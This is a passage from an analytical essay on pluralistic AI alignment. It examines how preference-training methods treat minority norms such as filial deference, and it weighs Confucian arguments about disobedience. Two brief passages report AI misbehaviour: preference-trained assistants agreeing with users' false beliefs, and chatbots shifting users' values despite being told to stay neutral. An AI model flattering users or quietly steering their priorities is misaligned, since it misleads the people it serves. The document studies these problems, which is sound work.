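A developer can give more weight to the minority's choices. In the example, B overtakes A when each minority comparison counts about 1.9 times, and C overtakes B at about 5.2 times. C has the lowest average value of the three, so too much weight also does harm. If the same minority made up 3% of the pool, each of its comparisons, including careless or dishonest ones, would have to count about 15 times before B won.

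Giving comparisons extra weight doesn't help a norm whose holders made none, so the developer may have to recruit them. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) recruited two native speakers of Chinese, two of Arabic and five of Japanese. They gathered questions about their own cultures and rated nine language models' answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then trained four small models with DPO, pairing the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 against human-written ones.

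The average score of Google's Gemma 2 on questions about social norms rose from 7.55 to 7.90 for Chinese culture, from 6.33 to 6.93 for Arab culture and from 5.67 to 5.80 for Japanese culture. General preference datasets usually helped less, even when they were several times larger. But models with little initial knowledge of a culture often still scored poorly after preference training. Mistral's overall Japanese score, for example, went from 2.34 to 2.35. Further pretraining on Japanese text raised three models' scores by one to three points, and training on the native speakers' preferences then added only 0.1 to 0.4. More text may therefore help more than more comparisons when a model has learned little about a norm.

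The norms in this study were also easy to collect. Native speakers could answer between 87% and 100% of the social-norm questions without looking anything up, and a second set of annotators gave similar ratings. Two people may well be enough to report a custom that nearly everyone knows, but their answers are much weaker evidence about whether an eldest child should go abroad, since people in the same country presumably disagree about that.

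For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. The researchers then trained seven models on different groups' ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White people's ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black people's. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. The study comes close to the missing experiment on family advice because, by design, only the annotators differed. But it measured two qualities of the writing rather than what the models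 advised.

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's label. Some of that advantage may come from having more data, since the 1,761 answers had 5,475 ratings. Five-point scales reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no labels.

A rating scale could help the minority in the 80/20 pool. If everyone converts their values to a five-point scale in the same way, B averages 4.8, while A and C each average 4.2. Unlike comparisons, the ratings record that the majority hardly minds B and that the minority can't accept A. Standard DPO requires the developer to convert the ratings into wins and losses, which discards this information.

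### What better representation costs

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no method can closely represent a diverse population, stay computationally tractable, and withstand manipulation or changing conditions all at once. They call this a trilemma. They estimate that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while representing the whole world would take 10 million to 100 million. Their estimate of what developers collect looks low, since the Community Alignment dataset alone contains far more.

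Their lower bound on computation grows as $2^d$, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context of a judgment. With 50 dimensions, $2^d$ is about a quadrillion. The bound applies to meeting strict standards across a global population, so it may matter little to a developer who wants to add one known norm.

Their definition of representativeness is a bigger problem for minorities, because a system counts as representative if its estimate of the population's average value is close to the true average. In the 80/20 pool, a system that always gives answer A and correctly estimates its average value at 8.0 is perfectly representative, even though the minority gets nothing. Estimating one such average doesn't require an especially large sample. About 18,000 randomly chosen people are enough to get within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 95% confidence, however large the population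 is.

Recruiting at random is an expensive way to reach small groups. To collect 200 comparisons from people who hold a norm shared by 3% of the population, a developer who recruits at random needs about 6,700 comparisons in total. For a norm held by one person in 10,000, the total is two million. A developer who knows whom to approach needs only the 200, but still has to find those people. Sahoo and colleagues suggest cutting costs by concentrating on a core of perhaps 30 values, such as human rights, but that list could easily leave out deference to elders.

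### Maximizing the score of the worst-off group

Instead of changing the pool, a developer can change how its choices combine. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then train the language model to please whichever group is doing worst. The quantity to maximize is

$$\min_{u}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

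where $r_u$ is the score from group u's reward model. If the developer doesn't know the groups, an algorithm can look for them. It starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the groups settle.

Without the penalty, the worst-off group in the 80/20 pool gets 0 from A, 8 from B and 7 from C, so B is the best single answer. A model that gives B three quarters of the time and C one quarter does slightly better, because both groups then average 8.5.

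Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2, with simulated preferences. The 80% majority liked positive reviews, and the 20% minority liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that ignored the minority's wish for brevity, while the new method produced short, positive ones. These reviews could satisfy both groups because neither had a strong preference about the trait the other wanted. No such compromise is possible in the eldest child's case if one person insists on C and another insists on A.

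In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators. With ten majority annotators for every minority one, a single reward model correctly predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. A language model trained on the reward model's scores beat the original model in 55% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. With the new method, the win rates were 57.5% by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's.

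That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the method seems to have learned from two groups of equal size. With equal groups, ordinary training reached 56% and 52%. So it is unclear whether the algorithm would find a small minority by itself. If the developer allows for only two groups, a minority that makes up 3% of the pool may well be absorbed into one of them. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a less computationally demanding way to combine preferences, also describes the new method as unstable to train and computationally demanding, since it needs several reward models.

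The formula does not account for group size, which protects small minorities but can give them too much power. Suppose one annotator in 10,000 belongs to a recognized group that values A and B at 0 and C at 5. That group is worst off whatever the model answers, so the method always gives C, and the majority's value falls from 10 to 7. Any group can decide for everyone in this way if it would be worst off even with its own favourite answer. The developer could require a minimum group size, but that might exclude the small religious order.

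Preference comparisons also don't show who is worst off. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of the minority's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But the minority then no longer looks worse off than the majority, and the method picks A. The developer therefore needs to put different groups' scores on one scale. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace each score with the answer's average chance of beating the others. On that scale, the method gives B about 98% of the time in the 80/20 pool. This convention is sensible, but it assumes that two groups are equally well off if the answers they receive win equally often.

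### Giving different groups different answers

A compromise is unnecessary if the model can answer different people differently. Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which produced the improvement for the worst-off group in their coffee study. The developer lists the groups in advance, and a person may belong to several. GLHF keeps a mix of answers for each group. When someone arrives, it combines the mixes of that person's groups, collects one comparison from them and updates the mixes. GLHF is meant to ensure that people in each listed group do not, on average, strongly prefer any fixed mix of answers to the answers they receive.

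If the list includes both groups in the 80/20 pool and the model can identify each person's group, the majority gets A and the minority gets C. Everyone then has a value of 10, which no single answer can achieve for both groups.

Small groups need much more data. If a group makes up a share p of the population, there are m possible answers and T people each give one comparison, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly in proportion to

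$$\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{T\,p}}$$

A 3% group therefore needs a total sample about 27 times as large as an 80% group does. Suppose there are three answers and two groups, and the developer wants 95% confidence that no fixed mix of answers would beat the model's mix by more than 55% to 45% in either group. The full formula then requires about 110,000 people from each group for a single prompt. Randomly sampling that many members of a 3% group would take about 3.6 million people. Guarantees like this usually greatly overstate how many people are needed, and GLHF did well in the coffee study with far fewer. But a religious order with 2,000 members is too small to meet the requirement.

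Group labels can also lead to stereotyping. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters in the same group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was between 0.33 and 0.44 within groups defined by gender, politics or ethnicity. People in the same group may agree more about norms concerning parents than about toxicity, but a model that relies on the label will still sometimes answer a daughter who disagrees with her community's norms as if she shared them.

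More detailed descriptions may help. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models profiles of Reddit communities and asked which of several comments, usually four, each community preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time. Models did better when they saw the community's conversations instead of a summary, and worse when the community was small. A model might therefore predict an order's norms better from a few pages of the order's own writing than from its name, although Reddit votes are a rough measure of norms.

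### Learning what one person prefers

A model can avoid group labels by inferring a person's outlook from their own choices. Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning gives the reward model an extra input z, a short list of numbers that represents the person's hidden context. The chance that this person prefers C to A is then

$$P(C \succ A \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,C,z) - r(x,A,z)\big)$$

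A second network estimates z from a few of the person's earlier comparisons. Training favours accurate predictions and penalizes estimates of z that are far from a standard distribution. Poddar and colleagues envisage asking a new user two to eight questions.

That could be plenty if the questions are well chosen. In the 80/20 pool, someone who picks C over A once has an 84% chance of belonging to the minority, and someone who does so twice has a 99% chance. If the minority is only 3% of the pool, those chances are 39% and 93%. Choices about holiday plans or entrance tests would reveal far less about who belongs to the minority.

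The published results come from simulated people. In a test with two kinds of people, one judged answers only by helpfulness and the other only by honesty, and the researchers removed comparisons on which they agreed. A reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 75% of the remaining choices, compared with 50% for an ordinary reward model. With four kinds of people, the figures were 61% and 53%. Real pools of people contain many more than four outlooks. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also reports a failure called posterior collapse, in which the estimates of z for different kinds of people become indistinguishable.

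Low-rank reward models are a simpler version of the same idea. They learn a small number of basic scores from the whole pool and treat each person's score as a weighted sum of them:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

The $\phi_k$ are the basic scores, which everyone shares, and the $w_{u,k}$ are person u's weights. For someone new, the developer keeps the basic scores and estimates only the weights, as *LoRe* (2025) describes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces the effort further by choosing comparisons based on how uncertain the model is about the person's answer. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites work in which ten comparisons were enough.

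If one basic score matches the majority's values in the 80/20 pool and another matches the minority's, suitable weights give the majority A and the minority C.

### Why a missing norm can stay missing

The low cost for new people depends on the original pool having contained the right kinds of disagreement. Suppose nobody in it cared about deference, and the basic scores capture only independence and practical care. A new annotator compares "Stay, because your parents need help" with "Stay, because your parents wish it". If every basic score rates the two answers equally, then

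$$r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\,\big(\phi_k(x,y_1) - \phi_k(x,y_2)\big) = 0$$

whatever her weights are. She could choose the second answer a hundred times, and the model would still give it a 50% chance of winning. The developer would need to learn a new basic score from people who judge by deference. Variational preference learning probably has a looser form of this limit, since its network learns to use z only in ways that helped to predict the original pool.

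*LoRe* also requires that its weights not be negative and that they add up to one, so each person's score is a weighted average of the basic scores. It therefore can't represent someone who dislikes everything those scores reward. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using simulated people with opposing tastes and a single basic score. *LoRe* predicted 51% of their choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%.

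Freedman proposes keeping the basic scores fixed for years and adding new people as society's values change. If a norm was absent at the start, the scores might be unable to express it for as long as they stay in use. In Freedman's system, a jury of personalized reward models ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. People can inspect the voting, but if the jury mirrors the 80/20 pool, all four voting rules that Freedman considers choose A over B, because rankings don't record how strongly the minority objects.

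### Tests of personalized reward models

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether personal weights help predict real people's choices, using 200 people from Community Alignment who had typically made about 225 comparisons each. Removing everything personal from the model changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For 60 people the model had not seen before, learning from 5 to 50 comparisons never worked better than treating them like everyone else, and learning from only five was 1.2 points worse. Personal weights did not reliably help on PRISM either. But when the researchers added a strong artificial difference between two groups to PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find differences of that kind.

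They also found a serious error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the general reward model that *LoRe* started from.

These results give good reason to doubt that ten comparisons can reveal someone's outlook in practice, but they are much weaker evidence about rare norms. If one comparison in a thousand concerned parents, perfect knowledge of each person's views on parents would raise average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, less than the noise in this test.

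Personalization can also work worst for the people who most need it. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP, and reported accuracy separately for people with common and rare preferences.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 57% | 88% | 31% | 79% |
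| Variational preference learning | 50% | 87% | 31% | 77% |
| P-RLHF, another personalized method | 70% | 89% | 70% | 78% |
| Giving the minority more weight | 73% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| PAFO | 75% | 91% | 74% | 79% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objective, which adds up errors over all comparisons and so favours common preferences even when the model could represent rare ones. PAFO first trains a reward model on everyone, then trains a further copy on each minority's comparisons. Finally, it trains a single student model on two losses:

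$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choices}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}$$

The student is trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty when its predicted probability differs from that of the specialist for the annotator's group. In the 80/20 pool, one specialist would score A three points above C, and the other would score C ten points above A. The student learns which gap to reproduce from the person's identity and past choices, so it needs group labels only during training. It has little information about someone with no past choices.

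PAFO helps minorities with almost no harm to the majority, but giving the minority more weight achieved nearly as much. A developer with limited money might reasonably start with reweighting.

### When a duty becomes a preference

A model that adapts to its user may repeat what the user already believes. Sahoo and colleagues cite evidence that preference training already leads assistants to agree with users' false beliefs. Personal reward models could make this worse. An eldest child who has always favoured answers about family duty would tend to get C, even if they are writing because they have begun to doubt that duty.

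The opposite case, a child who has never cared what their parents think, is more damaging for relational duties. That child would tend to hear A. But a relational duty is supposed to bind even children who don't want it, and a model that mentions the duty only to those who already accept it treats it as a matter of taste. The formula for the child's preferences also leaves out the parents, who may have the most at stake.

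A developer could limit the damage by using personal information to decide which considerations the model raises, but not which conclusion it reaches. The model might then give a child who has never thought about the case for staying the reasons to stay. This would not improve its score on any of the tests above, because they all measure how well a model predicts what people already prefer.

### Written rules instead of comparisons

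Picking C doesn't record a person's reason, but a rule can. For example, "Children should meet their parents' needs" and "Children should follow their parents' wishes" give different reasons for staying.

*C-VARC* tests whether such rules make good training material. It compares copies of two models trained on examples made from concrete Chinese rules of conduct with copies trained on examples made only from the names of abstract values. On a Chinese test of moral judgment, the copies trained on concrete rules scored higher, by 2.97 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12.82 for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models improved in all three repetitions. Qwen may have gained less because it comes from a Chinese company and had already learned more of these norms. The results support using concrete rules rather than abstract values, but the study didn't test whether rules work better than annotators' preference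 comparisons.

A language model extracted most of these rules from sources that included *People's Daily* and a question-and-answer site, and no single community wrote them. More than a quarter of the initial rules came from English-language collections. The collection follows China's official "core socialist values", and forty people reviewed 36,000 of the rules and rewrote those that conflicted with this framework. A regional or religious norm that contradicted it would presumably not have survived in its original form, however many people held it.

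*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used questions from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5, rather than the experts, then wrote five to eight rules for answering each question. The researchers tested whether other models could tell if a conversation broke the rules. DeepSeek 3.1 scored 98 out of 100 when the rules and the conversation were in English and 81 when both were in African languages. The larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 95 to 52.

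Machine translation may account for some of that drop, although the researchers filtered out poor translations. Nobody trained a model on these judgments, but an AI judge with the same weakness would produce unreliable preference data from a rule written in Yoruba, even if the rule was correct. A community might have to write its norms in English to get them applied properly.

In the 80/20 pool, if the rule is "An eldest child should not leave parents who need care", a consistent AI judge prefers C in every comparison. If it is "Arrange your parents' care before you leave", the judge prefers B. Whoever writes the rule therefore has far more influence than the 20% had as annotators, so it matters who is entitled to write it. If both rules are on the list, the judge has to decide between them. Large collections contain many such conflicts, and *C-VARC* presents 404,505 dilemmas built from the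 conflicts in its collection.

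## Whether norms of deference should be kept, and who speaks for a community

A model that never recommends answer C may misrepresent what many people believe, and a good survey could settle whether it does. A survey can't settle whether the model ought to recommend C, because a norm's popularity doesn't determine whether it is right. A developer who discovers that training has removed a norm still has to decide whether to restore it.

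Most of the dispute is about deference. Care for elders is an easier case, since few people would object to a model that takes frail parents' needs seriously.

### The case for keeping these norms

One argument comes from colonial history. Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, points out that colonial rule changed what colonized peoples believed about right and wrong. Varshney quotes the scholar Igboin, who wrote that colonial rule led Africans to abandon traditional norms and damaged "the spirit of we-feeling" that had held communities together. Varshney thinks a company repeats this pattern when it treats its own ethics as universally correct and gives other people no way to change its model. If eldest children in Lagos and Delhi all receive answer A, a foreign company has made one answer seem normal without arguing them out of their duty. On this view, the company wrongs the people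 who hold the norm even if A is good advice, because they had no say.

The comparison is loose, since colonial governments could use force and a user can ignore a chatbot. Varshney mainly proposes that communities should be able to adapt open models to their own values. For example, Jacaranda Health trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on Swahili text for use in East Africa. The complaint is therefore strongest for communities that lack the money or engineers to do this. It is also about procedure, so it gives developers a reason to consult people who believe in deference but doesn't show that those people are right.

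A different argument is that losing a norm can mean losing knowledge. Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that people's social position affects what they notice. For instance, primate researchers paid too little attention to females' role in shaping social hierarchies until more women entered the field. Someone who grew up with grandparents in the house may know that "we'll be fine" is what proud parents say when they are not fine. If no annotator has this kind of background, the developer loses a reason to doubt answer A as well as a vote for C.

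Barman and colleagues want developers to preserve disagreements instead of averaging them into a "pseudo consensus". They also ask whether developers should deliberately recruit people from marginalized groups beyond their share of the population. This is a good argument for including people who believe in deference, but a weaker one for recommending deference, since people can notice something important and still draw the wrong conclusion. Barman and colleagues would themselves keep racist and sexist values out of annotators' instructions, and they suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a boundary.

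### The case for letting some of them go

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that a model should not reproduce whatever values people hold, because some values lead to corruption, poverty and failed states. They want every model to meet a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and respect for the law, and would allow values to vary only above that minimum. Under this standard, a model used where bribery is normal should still refuse to help with a bribe.

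This standard excludes little when applied to family duty. Answer C is legal and need not contain anything false. A model may not exaggerate the parents' frailty to keep the child at home, because Kazeev and Phan rule out even well-meant deception. Without such deception, deference seems to fall among what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, so a case against it needs grounds beyond this standard.

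The most obvious objection to some norms of deference is that they divide work unequally. In a family that expects daughters or daughters-in-law to look after the old, "respect your elders" can mean that a woman gives up her wages and pension while her brothers keep theirs. A rule that only daughters must stop working is hard to reconcile with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to choose their employment freely, regardless of sex. But a duty that sons and daughters share equally and accept freely is compatible with that right.

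Deference can also override an adult's judgment about their own life. In *How Remonstration Fails*, Sarkissian (2023) recounts the criticisms of Chen Duxiu and Wu Yu, two Chinese writers born in the 1870s, who thought filial piety taught people to be servile towards every kind of authority. Sarkissian also cites a study, written with Emma Buchtel, in which authoritarian filial piety predicted passivity towards corruption. This finding doesn't prove that deference causes the passivity, and it is little evidence against reciprocal filial piety.

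Defenders often reply that the critics have misunderstood filial piety, because a good child has a duty to object when a parent is wrong.

### What the Confucian texts say about disobedience

Some of the classics support this reply. In the translation of the *Classic of Filial Piety* on the Chinese Text Project site, Confucius compares a son who challenges his father to ministers whose objections save a ruler from losing his state. But Sarkissian points out that the chapter gives no guidance on what the son should do if his father refuses to listen.

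Other texts mostly favour giving in when parents reject a son's objection. Even the *Analects* line about a son who keeps to his purpose is ambiguous. Eno (2015), in *Analects of Confucius*, translates it as "maintain respectfulness and do not disobey", and Sarkissian reports that most scholars read it this way. A passage in the *Book of Rites* tells a son to remain respectful even if his parents beat him until he bleeds. According to another early text, a son whose objection fails should do as his parents do, as if it had been his own idea.

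The fourth-century BCE philosopher Mencius thought that fathers and sons should not demand goodness of each other, because it could drive them apart. He tells of Kuang Zhang, who made such a demand, fell out with his father, and then sent away his own wife and children for the rest of his life. Scholars disagree about why he sent them away, but his wife and children suffered because of a quarrel between him and his father.

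The clearest defence of disobedience is in the *Xunzi*, a collection named after a third-century BCE Confucian. Sarkissian quotes its proverb "Follow *yi*, not your father", where *yi* means what is right. A filial son disobeys if obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or require him to behave like a beast. Elsewhere in the same chapter, which the Chinese Text Project titles *Way of the Son*, Confucius says that whether obedience is filial depends on the son's reason for it.

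Although the *Xunzi* limits obedience, it can support answer C on grounds of care. If the parents tell the eldest child to go but would be in danger alone, the first exception applies, and a filial child disobeys by staying.

Sarkissian concludes that the tradition is ambivalent at best, partly because the *Xunzi* had less influence than the *Mencius*, and that the critics' worry about obedience deserves to be taken seriously. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, is more sympathetic. Confucius recommends in the *Analects* that a son not reveal his father's theft. Huang argues that this is because an upright son ought to make his father upright too, and the best way is to remonstrate with him. Presumably a father is more likely to listen to a son who hasn't exposed him.

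The two readings are less opposed than they look. Sarkissian claims only that enough prominent passages support obedience to make it a plausible interpretation, and a modern family could still choose to follow the *Xunzi*. But a developer who wants a model to give "the Confucian view" has to take a side, and choosing the most influential view would leave out the *Xunzi*.

### When a community disagrees with itself

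Communities also argue about their own norms. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, describe cultures as emerging from continual debate and negotiation rather than as fixed objects. Varshney makes a similar point about Hinduism. Some of its schools reject its oldest scriptures, and it recognizes duties specific to a context (*viśeṣa-dharma*) rather than one code for everyone.

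Averaging a community's ratings hides its members' disagreement about norms of deference. Suppose 70% of the annotators from a minority community think a daughter should give up her job to look after her parents. They rate that advice 10 out of 10 and advice to keep the job 4. The other 30%, many of them daughters, rate giving up the job 0 and keeping it 10. The averages are 7.0 for giving up the job and 5.8 for keeping it, so even a reward model trained only on this community would give a higher score to advice that she stop working.

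The dissenters make up 0.9% of the whole pool. In ordinary training, they might still get the answer they want, because most annotators outside the community may agree with them. If the developer tries to protect the community by giving it its own reward model, or by giving its choices much more weight, those outside annotators have little or no influence, and the community's majority can more easily outvote the dissenters.

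This also affects the argument about moral knowledge. Barman and colleagues note that marginalized people can sometimes combine an insider's view with an outsider's. This fits a daughter who grew up with the norm and has come to reject it. If her knowledge is valuable for the same reason as her community's, a developer who keeps only the community's average view loses some of that valuable knowledge.

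*'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) warns that collecting more cultural data can reduce a culture to static stereotypes. These stereotypes may also be outdated, which is one proposed explanation for the Japanese results in the advice audit. In *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, Zhang and Lu object to treating groups as "static preference profiles" and would give more authority to the people most exposed to a system's harms than to representatives of a culture. For family duty, this would mean listening especially to those who provide care and those who need it, though they may still disagree with each other.

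Hiring annotators from the community may not be enough to find out what its members think. Peter and Devlin cite research in which annotators put what they thought the client expected ahead of their own views, and favour methods that leave room for debate, such as focus groups. That seems sensible, but a daughter may be reluctant to contradict her aunts in front of them, so researchers would also need to ask her privately.

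The people consulted also rarely make the decision. About 1,000 Americans contributed to a public version of Anthropic's constitution, which had little overlap with the company's own. According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. The contributors had far less authority than Coyne describes, in which designers can't simply set aside the participants' judgment.

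### Reasoning from the user's own commitments

A model could avoid choosing a spokesperson by starting from what this particular user cares about, so that neither the company nor the community's elders decide how the user should live. Kazeev and Phan support a version of this approach because they hold that the user's goal determines what counts as competent advice. If the eldest child wants both to honour the parents and to have a career, the model can look for a plan that achieves both. If the child believes that the Confucian tradition requires obedience, the model can mention that the *Xunzi* allows disobedience in some cases.

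The difficulty is that people often ask for advice because their commitments conflict. Three versions of the letter show how this approach compares with the other two.

| The letter | Keep the norm | Let the norm go | Start from the user's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents say they will manage | Consider whether pride or kindness is hiding a need, and keep C as an option | Accept the parents' decision unless they would be in danger | Ask what the child has seen, and how much the parents' words should count |
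| The family expects a daughter, but not her brothers, to give up work | Explain the duty, along with the objections that women in the community raise | Point out the unequal burden and suggest sharing the care | Ask whether she accepts the duty herself |
| The user rejects the norm | Explain what the relatives think is at stake | Help the user plan the move | Help the user plan the move |

In the first letter, the people who want to drop deference still defer to the parents' words. Those who favour C may be right that the parents don't mean what they say, but that possibility is a reason to learn more about the parents' condition before recommending anything.

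The daughter's letter is the hardest case for an approach based on the user's commitments. She may sincerely accept the duty to care for her parents because everyone has told her since childhood that it is hers, and a model that never questions this will simply help her resign. The critics of deference have the better argument here. A model can ask why her brothers are exempt without suggesting that her parents should go without care.

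Replying to the third letter with a lecture about duty would probably achieve little, and would treat a considered decision as a mistake. But the parents still have needs, even if their child rejects a norm. A model can reasonably ask who will look after them, then help with the move.

### Whether a conversation can stay neutral

Helping someone reason from their own commitments works only if the conversation doesn't change those commitments. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a model can affect people's priorities without recommending anything. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, one in each phase of the study. In one, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability has agreed to rent a home two hours away. Another involves a better job in another city,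 and the third involves a stepfather who wants an 18-year-old to study law. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered 19 questions about their own values.

Participants encountered AI only in the second phase. Fifty people each talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. Another fifty people read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

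The main score measured how much more weight people gave to personal values, such as independence and achievement, than to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the group that only read, this score rose by 0.43 points on a six-point scale among people who used ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These shifts, of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, are about as large as those from experiments designed to change people's values. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI in about six minutes, the difference had essentially vanished.

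Most of the shift came from people rating achievement and power as more important, while their ratings of concern for others changed little. The study is therefore evidence that a conversation can make personal ambition more prominent, but weaker evidence that it makes people care less about their families.

The cause is also uncertain. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' Western leanings contributed to the effect, but they didn't vary those leanings. People who talked to a model also spent about four minutes longer on the task than those who only read, so the extra time to think might explain some of the effect. The researchers did not score whether participants advised leaving or staying, so nobody knows whether the shift changed any recommendation. All the participants were Americans advising strangers, and an eldest child deciding about their own parents could react more strongly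 or hardly at all.

Even so, the result weakens the assumption that a model is neutral as long as it leaves the decision to the user. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much their priorities moved, so user satisfaction may be a poor indicator of the model's influence. The effect's short duration is reassuring if the eldest child talks to the parents or waits overnight before deciding, but less so if the child accepts the job during the conversation.
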